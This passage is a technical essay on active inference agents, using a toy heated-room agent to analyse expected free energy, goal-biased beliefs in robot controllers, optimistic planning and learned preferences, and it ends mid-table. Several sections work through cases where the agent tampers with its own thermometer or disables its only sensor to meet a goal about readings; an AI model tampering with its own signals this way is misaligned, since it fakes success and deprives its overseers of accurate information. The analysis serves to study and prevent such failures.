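Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o, s)]

The formulas differ in one place. The first uses the agent's belief about the state after the reading, and the second uses its belief before the reading. The difference between them is the expected information gain, so

Expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

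Millidge and colleagues conclude that the agent's curiosity comes from how researchers defined the score, not from minimising free energy. With a preference of 0.893 for "high", for instance, removing the information term from the standard score raises the faulty heater's result from 0.431 to 0.622 and leaves the reliable heater's at 0.325.

They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, but that depends on how one splits up C(o, s). If C(o, s) consists of a preference over readings and the agent's ordinary belief about the state given each reading, the free energy of the future reduces to the average surprise of the readings, which neither rewards nor penalises information.

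Their proposed replacement, the free energy of the expected future, is the KL divergence between the states and readings the agent predicts and those it prefers. It keeps the reward for information. It also becomes ordinary variational free energy once a real reading arrives, so the agent can use the same quantity for perception and planning. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes later work which found that an objective must measure this kind of divergence to produce a drive for information.

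De Vries and colleagues offer an answer that keeps expected free energy. They add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make some things more probable in advance:

- plans that leave the future state more varied
- states in which the readings are less noisy
- combinations of states and readings that would teach the agent about its own parameters

Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model amounts to minimising the average expected free energy of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) published a reviewed version under the same title, with experiments in a T-shaped maze, where the agent can visit a cue to find out which arm holds the reward, and in a grid world with a locked door. They report that the priors are enough to make an agent seek information.

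This answers half of the objection, since one quantity can now drive both perception and planning. But each epistemic prior is the exponential of a term the researchers wanted in the result. Unlike an ordinary prior, it also depends on the agent's own predictions. The reward for information is still a design choice, now written into the priors.

### Warming the thermometer instead of the room

Suppose the agent can also hold a lamp against the thermometer. The thermometer then always shows "high", and the room stays cold because both heaters are off. The agent's model represents this with a second hidden variable, which records whether the thermometer is working normally.

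Let the preference for "high" be 0.9, the strongest compatible with a goal about the room. The reliable heater produces "high" 90% of the time, so its risk is zero and its score equals its ambiguity, 0.325. The lamp produces "high" every time, slightly more often than the agent prefers, so its risk is 0.105. Its ambiguity is zero because the reading has no noise, so its score is also 0.105. The agent picks the lamp because its score is lower.

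The agent's model is correct, and the agent knows that the room is cold. But its goal is about the thermometer reading, so turning on a heater as well would leave the score at 0.105, and the agent has no reason to do it.

The lamp scores better than the reliable heater when the preference for "high" is above 0.5, and better than both heaters when it is above about 0.69. Strengthening the preference stopped the agent from accepting a cold room one day in five, but it also makes tampering more attractive. At 0.99, the lamp scores 0.010 and the reliable heater 0.470, where lower is better.

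Dropping the ambiguity term would help a little. With preferences over readings, the replacement score that Millidge and colleagues propose reduces to the risk alone. At a preference of 0.9, the reliable heater has a risk of zero and the lamp has a risk of 0.105, so the agent heats the room. The same holds for every preference that satisfies the likelihood constraint, but above about 0.96 the agent chooses the lamp again. The protection is also easy to bypass, because a device that made the thermometer show "high" nine times in ten would score exactly as well as a warm room.

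### Moving the goal to the room

The obvious remedy is to define the agent's preferences over the room's temperature instead of the sensor reading. With a preference of 0.99 for a warm room, the lamp on its own scores 4.605, because it leaves the room cold, and the reliable heater scores 0.335. The agent no longer tampers with the sensor as a substitute for heating the room.

The agent may still tamper with the thermometer while also heating the room. If it can turn on the reliable heater and hold the lamp to the thermometer, the risk is 0.010 and the ambiguity is zero, so the total falls from 0.335 to 0.010. The agent then warms the room and disables its only sensor. A stuck thermometer is perfectly predictable but gives no information about the room's temperature, which is a counterexample to De Vries and colleagues' claim that seeking well-predicted observations leads to accurate estimates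 of the state. The 2026 version leaves that claim out. The tampering does no harm while the heater works, but if the heater later broke, the agent would have no way of noticing.

A designer can add a preference for a working thermometer. If the designer also sets that preference to 0.99, using the lamp adds 4.6 to the score of any plan, so the agent leaves the thermometer alone. This works only for kinds of tampering that the designer has thought of and the model represents.

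Now suppose the model has no variable for the state of the thermometer, only "warm" and "cold", and the agent has to learn what the lamp does. It starts as if it had seen the lamp warm the room once and fail to once, so it gives the lamp an even chance of warming the room. It tries the lamp, sees "high" and infers that the room is warm with probability 0.82. Under the counting rule described earlier, it then adds 0.82 to its count of times the lamp warmed the room. The room is actually cold throughout, but after ten tries that all read "high", the agent puts the probability that the lamp warms the room at 0.85 and is 96% sure that the room is warm. A warm room would produce ten "high" readings in a row about a third of the time, so the agent has little reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

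This agent's goal still refers to the room. But under a preference of 0.99 for warm, the lamp now scores about 0.63, compared with 0.789 for the faulty heater (lower is better). The goal and the planning are both as the designer intended, yet the agent comes to prefer tampering with its thermometer over using a heater that works four times in five.

In larger agents, the designer may not know what the states mean. Champion and colleagues note that hidden states learned by neural networks may be so entangled and hard to interpret that nobody can say which to prefer. A learned state gets its meaning from the readings it predicts, so a state the designer takes for "the room is warm" may really stand for "the thermometer shows high". Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in principle, because they always satisfy the likelihood constraint. But they say preferences over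 readings will often be more practical, since a designer can write those before the agent has learned any states. Agents whose preferred states are hardest to specify are therefore the most likely to get goals about readings.

Preferences over states protect against tampering only to the extent that the agent's model allows the sensor reading to differ from the actual state of the room.

### The dark room

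An agent that disables its own thermometer to make the readings predictable illustrates an old objection. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises it against predictive processing, a family of theories, including active inference, in which the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. If that is the aim, people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them.

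A person in the room would get hungry, but Sun and Firestone, following the philosopher Colin Klein, argue that the hunger would be perfectly predictable, because it would grow until the person died. Predictable hunger therefore doesn't explain why minimising prediction error would make anyone leave.

The standard reply from active inference is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that most agents have prior beliefs, some of them inherited, under which being shut in a dark room is very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might find it less so. Sun and Firestone grant that this explains why the agent leaves the room, but they fear it makes the theory trivial. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay in them, then they dance because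 they predict they won't stand still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond in *Controlled Optimism* that the predictions that act as goals are optimistic and held with high precision. A person expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and this expectation leads them to look for food. Precision can shift, so a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh the bodily ones. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and keeps failing may lower that expectation, which then becomes an ordinary belief instead of a goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues also reject the charge that the theory is trivial, arguing that it makes definite predictions about what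 an organism will do once a researcher has specified the organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat satisfy every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. More importantly, they argue that a prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so appealing to optimistic predictions brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They also ask about pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, but if predictions worked as goals, the expectation should push this person towards drinking.

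This last example is a serious problem for the claim of Van de Cruys and colleagues that goals and predictions do not differ in essence, but not for an agent built as Champion and colleagues recommend, because such an agent can forecast one thing and aim for another. Its target, however, is effectively a desire. The charge of triviality also matters less here, since the designer of an artificial agent writes down C before the agent acts. If C gives "high" a preference of 0.9, for example, covering the thermometer so that it always shows "low" scores 2.303, and the agent won't do it.

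In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely instead on the reward for information. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period has a reason to explore, even if exploring brings surprises in the short term. They say that the information terms arise naturally from the mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, in which three of the same four people showed that the information term in the standard score is there by construction. The claim does fit the replacement score they proposed. Sun and Firestone reply that people also replay favourite songs and reread poems from which they have nothing left to learn.

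Whether curiosity keeps an artificial agent out of the dark depends on which expected free energy it uses. Suppose an agent with no preferences is running the faulty heater and could cover its thermometer. If its flat preferences concern readings, the plan scores 0.502 with the thermometer uncovered and 0.693 with it covered, and since lower is better, the agent leaves it uncovered. If they concern states, the plan scores 0.553 uncovered and 0.193 covered, so the agent covers it. The state version rewards low-noise readings whether or not they carry information. Seth and colleagues' reply therefore works for the version with goals about readings, which is also the version that encourages tampering.

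### Whether conflicting preferences would help

People are often unsure what they want, which has been suggested as a reason they rarely tamper with their own signals to the point of ruin. If an agent switches between conflicting preferences, an action that fakes success by one standard may fail by another, so the agent may serve the real goal better than a consistent agent would.

We can test this in the room by adding an occupant, who says "warm" with probability 0.9 when the room is warm and 0.2 when it is cold. The agent can do one thing at a time, and it can influence what the occupant says only by changing the temperature. At each step it acts on one of two preferences, chosen at random: 0.9 for a "high" thermometer reading, or 0.9 for hearing "warm". When it acts on the thermometer preference, it uses the lamp (0.105, against 0.325 for the reliable heater). When it acts on the occupant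 preference, it turns on the reliable heater (0.325, against 1.863 for the lamp). The room is warm half the time, which is more often than if the agent had only the thermometer preference.

A consistent agent that has both preferences does better still. For this agent, the lamp scores 1.968, because the occupant will probably complain, and the reliable heater scores 0.650, so it heats the room every time. The improvement came from the second signal, which the agents could not fake, and the inconsistent agent got only half of it. If the agents could fake the occupant's answers too, neither would keep the room warm.

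A designer who doesn't know which signal best tracks the temperature has a good reason to spread the goal over several signals, so that no single faulty or faked one decides what the agent does. But this only works if the agent weighs the signals together instead of obeying a different one each time.

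## When the goal distorts what the agent believes

So far the room agent has used its goal only to compare plans, not to estimate the temperature. Many active inference controllers for robots, which handle continuous quantities such as joint angles, instead represent the goal as an expectation about the present. If the room agent worked this way, its model would predict that the room is at 21°, and a colder reading would count as a prediction error. The agent could remove the error by warming the room, but it could also reduce it by changing its belief about how warm the room is.

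### A broken heater

Suppose the heater is broken, the thermometer correctly shows 15° and the goal is 21°. Leaving out constants, the free energy is

F = ½ [π_o (o − μ)² + π_g (μ − g)²]

Here o is the reading, μ is the temperature the agent believes, and g is the goal. The two πs are precisions, which set how strongly the reading and the goal count. The belief that minimises F is a weighted average:

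μ = (π_o o + π_g g) / (π_o + π_g)

If the goal and the thermometer have equal precision, the agent believes that the room is at 18°. If the goal counts three times as much as the thermometer, it believes 19.5°. The error comes from treating the goal as evidence about the temperature, not from a fault in the thermometer or the arithmetic.

With a working heater, the agent can also lower F by bringing the reading closer to the belief, so it turns up the heating at a rate proportional to π_o (μ − o). As the room warms, the belief stays between the reading and the goal until all three meet at 21°. The distortion then disappears, so a designer may never notice it if they test the agent only in rooms it can heat.

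The table shows the belief in the broken room when the thermometer has a precision of 1.

| Precision of the goal | Believed temperature | Gap between belief and reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15° | 0° |
| 1 | 18° | 3° |
| 3 | 19.5° | 4.5° |
| Very large | Almost 21° | Almost 6° |

The gap in the last column drives the heater. An agent with a perfectly accurate belief would have no gap and would do nothing. The agent that tries hardest to heat the room has the least accurate belief about it.

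The distortion can be small, though. If the thermometer counts three times as much as the goal, the agent believes 16.5°. That is only 1.5° from the reading, but a thermometer precision of 3 multiplies the gap to 4.5, the same push as in the third row. That precision also multiplies any noise in the thermometer.

### Control from a false model

Engineers used a controller of this kind long before active inference. PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, the standard feedback method in industry, adjusts a machine according to the present error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) derives it from an agent with a deliberately false model.

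Their agent believes that the world returns to the target by itself:

rate of change of x = −α (x − g)

In the simulations α is 100,000, so the agent expects any deviation to vanish almost at once. Baltieri and Buckley also give the sensors a low precision, which lets the expectation dominate the belief. The believed state then settles on the target whatever the sensors show, and minimising free energy through action gives

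rate of change of action = π_o (g − o) + π_o′ (g′ − o′) + π_o″ (g″ − o″)

One prime marks a speed and two mark an acceleration. This is a standard way of writing PID control. The three precisions serve as the controller's gains, which an engineer would normally tune by hand.

They tested a version without the derivative term as a cruise control for a simulated car with a target of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds they added a force, such as wind, that the model did not represent, and the controller brought the car back to its target speed. They then let 20 simulated cars learn their own precisions before the disturbance. These cars spent less time away from the target than cars with fixed precisions, but their speed varied more because they also reacted more to sensor noise.

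A false model can therefore support good control. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) describes an agent that has to bring a sliding block to rest at a target. The agent's model contains an imaginary spring that pulls the block there. The paper compares this agent with a conventional controller that first estimates the block's position and then decides how to push. When an unmodelled force acted on the block, the conventional controller misjudged the position and let the block drift away, while the active inference agent withstood such forces.

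This result supports integral control more than mixing goals with beliefs. Baltieri and Buckley show that their agent's robustness is equivalent to integral action, and they mention the lack of integral action as one reason the conventional controller fails. An engineer could add integral action to that controller without changing its beliefs.

Their other argument for the mixed design concerns animals. Under control theory's separation principle, estimating first and controlling second is optimal if certain conditions hold. *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory* (2018) points out that one condition is an accurate copy of the outgoing motor commands, which active inference does not use. The lack of a copy may matter for a theory of the brain, but a robot's software can usually record the commands it sends.

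### Blocked arms and false alarms

When an obstacle blocks a robot, the distortion lasts. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, simulated a two-joint arm that hit an obstacle on its way to a target. At one moment the sensor on the first joint read −0.355 radians, the goal was −0.2, and the controller's belief was −0.304. The formula for the room would give −0.278, halfway between the reading and the goal. The results differ because the arm's controller also has a belief about speed, which was that the blocked joint was still moving towards the goal at 0.053 radians per second.

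The blocked controller also kept increasing its command because the gap between its belief and the reading never closed. When the obstacle went away, the arm overshot. The room agent would similarly overshoot its target temperature if someone repaired its heater after an hour of increasingly strong commands.

*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) acknowledges that active inference controllers are "intentionally biased towards the target", and warns that this is a problem if other parts of the robot need an accurate estimate. It also reports that control improved when the controller learned the precision of its own sensors, but the learned values no longer described the sensors' noise. When the controller also learned the precision of its expectations about movement, performance fell significantly.

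The broken room shows why the learned values go wrong. The learning rule that Baioumy and colleagues analyse sets the sensor's variance to the squared difference between reading and belief. If both precisions start at 1, the agent believes 18° while the thermometer shows 15°, so the agent estimates a variance of 9. It then gives the thermometer less weight and believes 20.4°, which raises the estimated variance further. If it keeps alternating between the two updates, the belief settles at about 20.8°, and the agent treats an exact thermometer as typically wrong by almost six degrees.

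The same gap can also cause false alarms. An earlier paper, *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021), examines controllers that treat a large prediction error as a sign of a broken sensor. When an arm with working sensors received a new target, its prediction errors rose sharply. The paper gives no count of false alarms. According to the paper, an older system avoided the problem with a very loose threshold, but a threshold tight enough to catch small faults would produce many false alarms.

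In that older system, the controller responds to a fault by setting the faulty sensor's precision to zero. If the room agent did this to its only thermometer, only the goal would be left in the average. The agent would believe the room was at 21° and stop adjusting the heating.

### Taking the goal out of perception

Both papers by Baioumy and colleagues address this with an unbiased controller, which replaces g in the weighted average with a forecast based on its previous belief about position and speed. The goal now affects only a separate rule that chooses an action for the believed state. In the broken room, the forecast and the thermometer both give 15°, so the agent believes 15°. The rule then compares 15° with the 21° goal and calls for heat. A poor forecast can still make the agent's belief wrong, but the error no longer depends on the goal.

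Baioumy and colleagues tested each controller on 100 simulated reaching tasks, and repeated the tasks with an obstacle that blocked the arm for one to three seconds. The table gives the averages, with angles converted to degrees.

| | Standard, free | Unbiased, free | Standard, blocked | Unbiased, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the believed joint angles | 2.4° | 0.03° | 9.7° | 0.03° |
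| Final distance from the target | 0.002° | 0.33° | 0.003° | 0.30° |
| Overshoot | 0.1% | 8.4% | 43.9% | 11.7% |
| Time to settle | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 5.0 s | 5.9 s |

The unbiased controller's estimates are far better, and an obstacle hardly affects them. But the arm stopped further from the target in both conditions, and without an obstacle it also overshot more and took longer to settle. A third of a degree may not matter for stacking fruit, the kind of work the paper addresses. But based on these figures, a designer whose robot never meets obstacles would have little reason to switch to the unbiased controller.

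The lower overshoot after a collision is not clear evidence against biased beliefs either, because the unbiased design also let the researchers cap the accumulated part of the command, which alone would reduce overshoot. On a real seven-joint arm, the standard controller overshot when a person held the arm and let go, while the unbiased one behaved well. The standard controller also never caught up with a moving target, partly because it accepts only target positions, while the unbiased one can also follow target speeds.

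In the 2021 paper, Baioumy and colleagues simulated a fault in which the position sensor of one joint froze after eight seconds. The unbiased controller recovered within 60 milliseconds by ignoring the sensor and relying on a camera. The joint finished 0.15° from its target, compared with 9.6° when the controller kept using the frozen sensor. They did not run the standard controller on this test, so it shows that unbiased errors can reveal a sensor fault, but not how much better they do this than the standard controller's errors.

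### Planning that assumes good luck

A related mistake can occur in planning. In planning as inference, the agent imagines that it has succeeded and asks which plan would best explain the success. One common method gives each outcome a probability of "success" equal to exp(R), where the reward R is zero or negative. The score of a plan is then the logarithm of its total probability of success:

score = ln E[exp(R)]

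Suppose one plan has even odds of a reward of 0 or −10, and another gives −1 for certain. The gamble scores ln(0.5 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰) = −0.69, and the sure plan scores −1. The agent chooses the gamble because its score is higher, although its average reward is −5.

The bad outcome has almost no effect on the score because exp(−10) is close to zero, and a reward of −1,000 would give nearly the same score. Once the agent assumes success, it becomes 99.995% sure that the gamble went well, even though that success has not happened.

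Rosas and colleagues give an identity that makes this precise. The score equals the highest average reward minus KL divergence that the agent could get by choosing new odds for the world, where the divergence measures how far the new odds are from the real ones. The agent therefore plans as if it could shift the odds in its favor, subject to a penalty. The penalty for turning an even chance into near certainty is about ln 2, or 0.69, which is less than the 1 that the agent would lose by playing safe.

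Adding a strength parameter β, like the one used earlier to turn rewards into preferences, changes the score to (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]. At β = 0.1 the gamble scores −3.80, and the sure plan scores higher. As β grows, each plan's score approaches the reward of its best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Raising β brought agents that minimise expected free energy closer to reward maximisation, but here it makes the agent more reckless.

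Expected free energy avoids the mistake because it takes the logarithm before averaging. Apart from a constant that both plans share, the average of −ln C is 5 for the gamble and 1 for the sure plan. The gamble's entropy, or the information it might yield, can lower its total by at most 0.69, so the agent chooses the sure plan. Sophisticated inference and the free energy of the expected future also average logarithms, so they avoid the mistake.

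Planning as inference can also be repaired by using what Rosas and colleagues call the soft Bellman equation, which keeps the logarithm of an average for the agent's own actions but uses an ordinary average for what the world does. The agent can then revise its choices without assuming that the world will respond favourably. If it starts by giving both plans equal probability and samples its choice, it takes the gamble 1.8% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent that conditions fully on success.

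The mistake does no harm if each action has only one possible result, because both orders of averaging then give the same answer. It matters when a plan has a real chance of going badly, which is when a designer would most want the agent to be cautious.

### Kulveit on fixed beliefs

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, argues that wishes and beliefs do share one mechanism. He explained this view in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Like Van de Cruys and colleagues, he thinks some expectations act as goals because evidence does not easily change them. For example, evolution fixed our expectation about body temperature, so a person who gets cold cannot learn to expect the cold and has to act to get warm.

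Researchers call these expectations "fixed priors", a name that Kulveit finds unfortunate. They can be few and simple because a person learns the rest. Someone who has learned to expect to wear a sweater on a cold day will pick one up before going out, so the learned belief acts as a goal.

Filan objects that beliefs and desires should work in opposite directions. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire should lead the agent to change the world. Kulveit answers that the difference lies at the edge of the body. He imagines a muscle that can only signal how contracted it is, which makes it a sense organ like any other. He then supposes that the muscle can also move a little. The brain sends the same message as before, a predicted contraction of 0.75, but the muscle, which is at 0.6, now contracts until the prediction is right.

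Filan also asks why someone who predicts holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of a hand holding one. Kulveit replies that convincing fakes are rare, and that people might fall for them more often if they were easy to make. He cites experiments in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own when an experimenter strokes it in time with their real, hidden hand. His answer depends on fakes being rare, which they may not be for an artificial agent with access to its own sensors.

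He also describes action as conditioning on the future, which means inferring where my muscles are most likely to be now, given that I will be holding the cup. Planning as inference has the same form. This works for reaching because muscles usually do what the brain predicts, but an agent that chose investments this way would assume good luck.

Kulveit accepts that the shared mechanism makes beliefs less accurate, and treats this as a prediction of the theory. If the theory is right, people should be prone to wishful thinking, such as mistaking a stranger for a friend they hope to meet. He suggests that this could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. He offers no test, and wishful thinking has other possible explanations, so its existence is weak evidence for this one.

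### What separation costs

For an artificial agent, the simplest solution is to keep the preference distribution separate, as Champion and colleagues recommend in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The discrete agents in the earlier sections already work this way, so a stronger preference for a warm room does not by itself change how they read the thermometer.

The goal can still distort beliefs in agents that keep no record of their own actions. Such an agent has to infer what it did, and the standard method gives more weight to plans with a good score. For example, with the preference of 0.99 for warm and γ = 10, an agent that happens to have used the faulty heater is 99% sure that it used the reliable one. So even after a "low" reading, it puts the probability of a warm room at 0.98. An agent that recorded its actions would not have this problem and would put the probability at one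 third.

Separating the goal from the agent's beliefs does make the theory somewhat less unified. In the mixed design, one free energy governs both belief and action, and the agent can reduce it by changing either. Once the goal is separate, the agent needs variational free energy for perception and expected free energy for planning, and Champion and colleagues call the two "very different". They are still connected because planning uses forecasts based on the beliefs that perception produces, but a conventional controller that estimates the state before acting has the same connection.

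Baioumy and colleagues keep a single free energy in their unbiased controller, but the goal enters it as the squared difference between the action taken and the action computed by a separate rule. They note that this rule can be any controller, and they suggest PID. Minimising the free energy then means taking the action the rule computes, so the rule explains the agent's choice of action and the free energy adds little.

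An agent with a separate goal also has no built-in tendency towards wishful thinking, so Kulveit's prediction no longer applies. A neuroscientist who thinks that people's wishes do affect what they perceive may therefore want to keep the mixed design, but an engineer who wants the agent to notice that the heater is broken has good reason to abandon it.

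## Whether the goal survives learning

So far, the room agent's preference for a warm room has been a number the designer set. An agent can also learn its preferences from its own experience or from an expert, and the source affects how long they last. A preference set by the designer keeps its value until someone changes it, although the states it refers to may change. A preference learned from the agent's own experience changes with the agent's circumstances. One learned from an expert stops changing when the demonstrations end, but it reflects the expert's circumstances as well as their wishes.

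### Learning preferences by counting

Researchers usually make preferences learnable by applying the same counting rule that agents use for the rest of the model. Suppose the agent starts with counts of 8 for warm and 2 for cold, which give a preference of 0.8 for warm. Both heaters then break, and the agent spends 40 steps in the cold. The counts are now 8 and 42, so the preference for warm has fallen to 8/50, or 0.16.

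When someone repairs the heaters, the agent doesn't use them. The table gives each option's total score before and after the cold spell. Lower scores are better.

| Option | Preference of 0.8 | Preference of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable heater | 0.548 | 2.158 |
| Faulty heater | 0.360 | 1.361 |
| Both heaters off | 2.110 | 0.675 |

At the 16th cold step, the preference drops below about 0.31, the level below which the agent chooses the cold. Each further cold step adds another count, so the preference keeps falling. Larger starting counts only delay this. With 800 and 200 instead of 8 and 2, the same 40 steps lower the preference to 0.77, and the agent starts choosing the cold after nearly 1,600 steps.

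The preference can move even if nothing breaks. Suppose the agent finds out the true temperature after each step and always takes the option with the lowest total. At any preference between about 0.31 and 0.91, it picks the faulty heater, which warms the room 80% of the time. If the counts are large enough for chance variation to average out, the preference drifts towards 0.8. Agents that start at 0.5 and 0.9 therefore end up with the same goal, determined by the heater's failure rate. Above 0.91, the agent uses the reliable heater and its preference climbs towards 1.

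### Agents that came to like holes and walls

Sajid and colleagues tested preference learning in a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. The agents started with no preference between outcomes. In some runs the agent kept falling into the hole and came to prefer holes, while in others it kept finding the frisbee and came to prefer the frisbee. When an agent also had to learn its observation model, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

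The paper doesn't treat this as a failure, because it counts an agent as successful if the agent learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, whatever an observer thinks of the result. That definition may suit a theory of how organisms settle into a niche, but a designer who wanted the frisbee would still see a failure. The paper acknowledges that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable when the designer has a particular reward in mind.

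Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) later ran a larger test, described in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They trained a neural network to model a 16-by-16 lake and then froze the network, so that any later change in an agent's behaviour came from its preferences. Ten agents played 50 episodes of 50 steps each and updated their preference counts after every episode. The researchers varied how often the map of the lake changed.

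On a constant map, the agents kept to a small patch and became increasingly certain that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, their routes varied most between episodes. When it changed at every step, they came to prefer two places and went to whichever was nearer. The agents on the constant map also started every episode from the same square, while the others started from different squares, so how often the map changed may not explain the whole difference.

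In a three-dimensional room, agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the counts for grey walls built up.

In another experiment, agents deleted old preference counts every five episodes. This forgetting kept them exploring, but even on a constant map, one agent slowly lost its preference for one state and developed one for another. Forgetting may stop an agent from getting stuck with a bad preference, but it also removes good ones.

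Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who lets an agent learn its own preferences gives up "the only clear communication channel" for controlling it. They advise against using the method in autonomous vehicles, for example, unless someone supervises the learning until the preferences are precise.

### Learning preferences from experts

One way to supervise the learning is to take the preferences from an expert. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs. The network predicts what the expert would observe next given the present observation, and the agent uses this prediction as its preference. The method suits the mountain-car problem because a preference learned from an expert favours rolling backwards first, which a preference centred on the hilltop penalises.

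They report that agents with learned preferences did better than agents with a fixed preference for the goal, which made little progress with the car. The paper's text and its list of experimental settings are inconsistent about which run was which, so this comparison needs some caution. Their method beat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations, on both problems where they compared the two. But copying the expert's actions worked about as well with the car and better at balancing a pole on a cart.

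The agent stops updating these preferences after training, so forty steps in the cold wouldn't change them. But the demonstrations record what the expert achieved, which may differ from what the expert wanted. If the expert had only the faulty heater, the room was warm 80% of the time, and the agent learns a preference of 0.8 for a warm room. Given both heaters, it then picks the faulty one, although the expert would have preferred the reliable one.

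*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious version, in which an agent infers other agents' world models, including their preferences, and acts to fulfil those preferences. The goal could keep changing as the agent learned more about the people it served. The agent would still have to work out whether someone sits in a cold room by choice or because the heater is broken.

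These experiments are small and several years old, but later work has not replaced them. Torresan and colleagues still cited both 2021 papers in December 2025, and the agents in their own experiments had fixed preferences.

### Goals as the states a system usually occupies

Counting turns what usually happens to an agent into what it prefers. On the physical reading of the free energy principle, this is what a preference is. A system that lasts keeps returning to certain states, so over a long time it has a stable distribution p(x), which gives the share of time it spends in each state x. This is its steady-state density. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, write the system's motion as

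rate of change of x = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p(x)) + noise

Here ∇ is the slope and Γ is the strength of the random fluctuations. The Γ term pushes the system towards more probable states, while the Q term moves it among equally probable ones. The system therefore behaves as if it were seeking the states it usually occupies, which the paper calls goal states.

An unheated house shows the difficulty. If it is 5° outside, the temperature indoors stays around 5°, so the house has a "goal" of 5°. Now suppose the house has a thermostat set to 21°. For each degree the house is below 21°, the heater supplies three times as much heat as the walls lose for each degree the house is warmer than the outside. The temperature indoors settles at (5 + 3 × 21)/4, or 17°. If the outside temperature then falls to −3°, the house settles at 15°.

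On the physical reading, the goal has changed from 17° to 15° because the weather changed. Most people would say that the goal was 21° all along and that the heating missed it by 4° and then by 6°. The physical reading cannot express this, because whatever the system does in the long run counts as its goal. Whether a goal survives a change in the environment is then a trivial question.

Friston and colleagues describe the physical argument in itself as "just a theoretical exercise". They reply that an engineer designing an agent works in the opposite direction, first writing a model whose priors define the intended steady state and then building a system that moves towards it. Because the goal is set before the agent acts, the agent can fail to reach it, and changes in the environment don't alter it. This reply is convincing as long as the priors stay fixed, but if an agent learns its preferences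 by counting what it encounters, its goal again depends on what happens to it.

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues also allow an agent to learn its preferences over time. The preference distribution in their risk term is the probability of external states given the agent's data so far. The room agent could lose its preferences this way.

### The dispute over the physics

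Critics doubt that the physical argument works even for natural systems. The argument applies to systems with a Markov blanket, which is a boundary made up of sensory and active states. Once the state of this boundary is known, the inside of the system is statistically independent of the outside. For the room agent, the boundary is the thermometer reading and the heater switches.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of this boundary in the literature. One restricts which states may directly influence which others, and the other concerns the system's long-run statistics. They constructed simple systems showing that either definition can hold without the other. They also gave a counterexample to a central step in the original argument, which held that the inside of every such system moves as if it were minimising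 the free energy of beliefs about the outside.

Friston and colleagues concede that early papers left a condition unstated. They reply that the counterexamples fall outside the principle, which covers only systems that satisfy both definitions and whose parts are sparsely connected. They also accept that the "belief" attributed to the inside of a system can be arbitrarily far from the correct Bayesian answer, but they consider this unremarkable.

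That defence leaves open how many systems qualify. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the principle cannot describe them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the logic but rejects the premise, citing work in which a blanket becomes almost certain as a system gains dimensions. However, that work counts "soft" blankets, which do not completely seal off the inside. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) offers contrary evidence from two standard models of systems out of equilibrium. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley raised related doubts in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* Friston replied, as did Heins and Da Costa in a separate response.

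The outcome matters for the claim that everything that persists has goals. It matters much less for the room agent, because Biehl and colleagues say their objections do not affect agents designed to minimise expected free energy.

### When the states change

A designer can prevent drift by fixing C, but C assigns probabilities to states, and an agent that does structure learning may revise what the states are. Suppose the designer gave 0.8 to "warm" and 0.2 to "cold", and the agent then discovers that "warm" covers two situations, one where the heater is on and one where the house is on fire. Expected free energy contains no rule for dividing the 0.8 between them.

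The table compares the reliable heater with a dangerous one that always warms the room but sets the house on fire half the time. The thermometer shows "high" 90% of the time in both kinds of warm room, so the scores differ only because of how the preference is divided.

| How the agent divides the preference | Warm from heater | Warm from fire | Cold | Reliable heater | Dangerous heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
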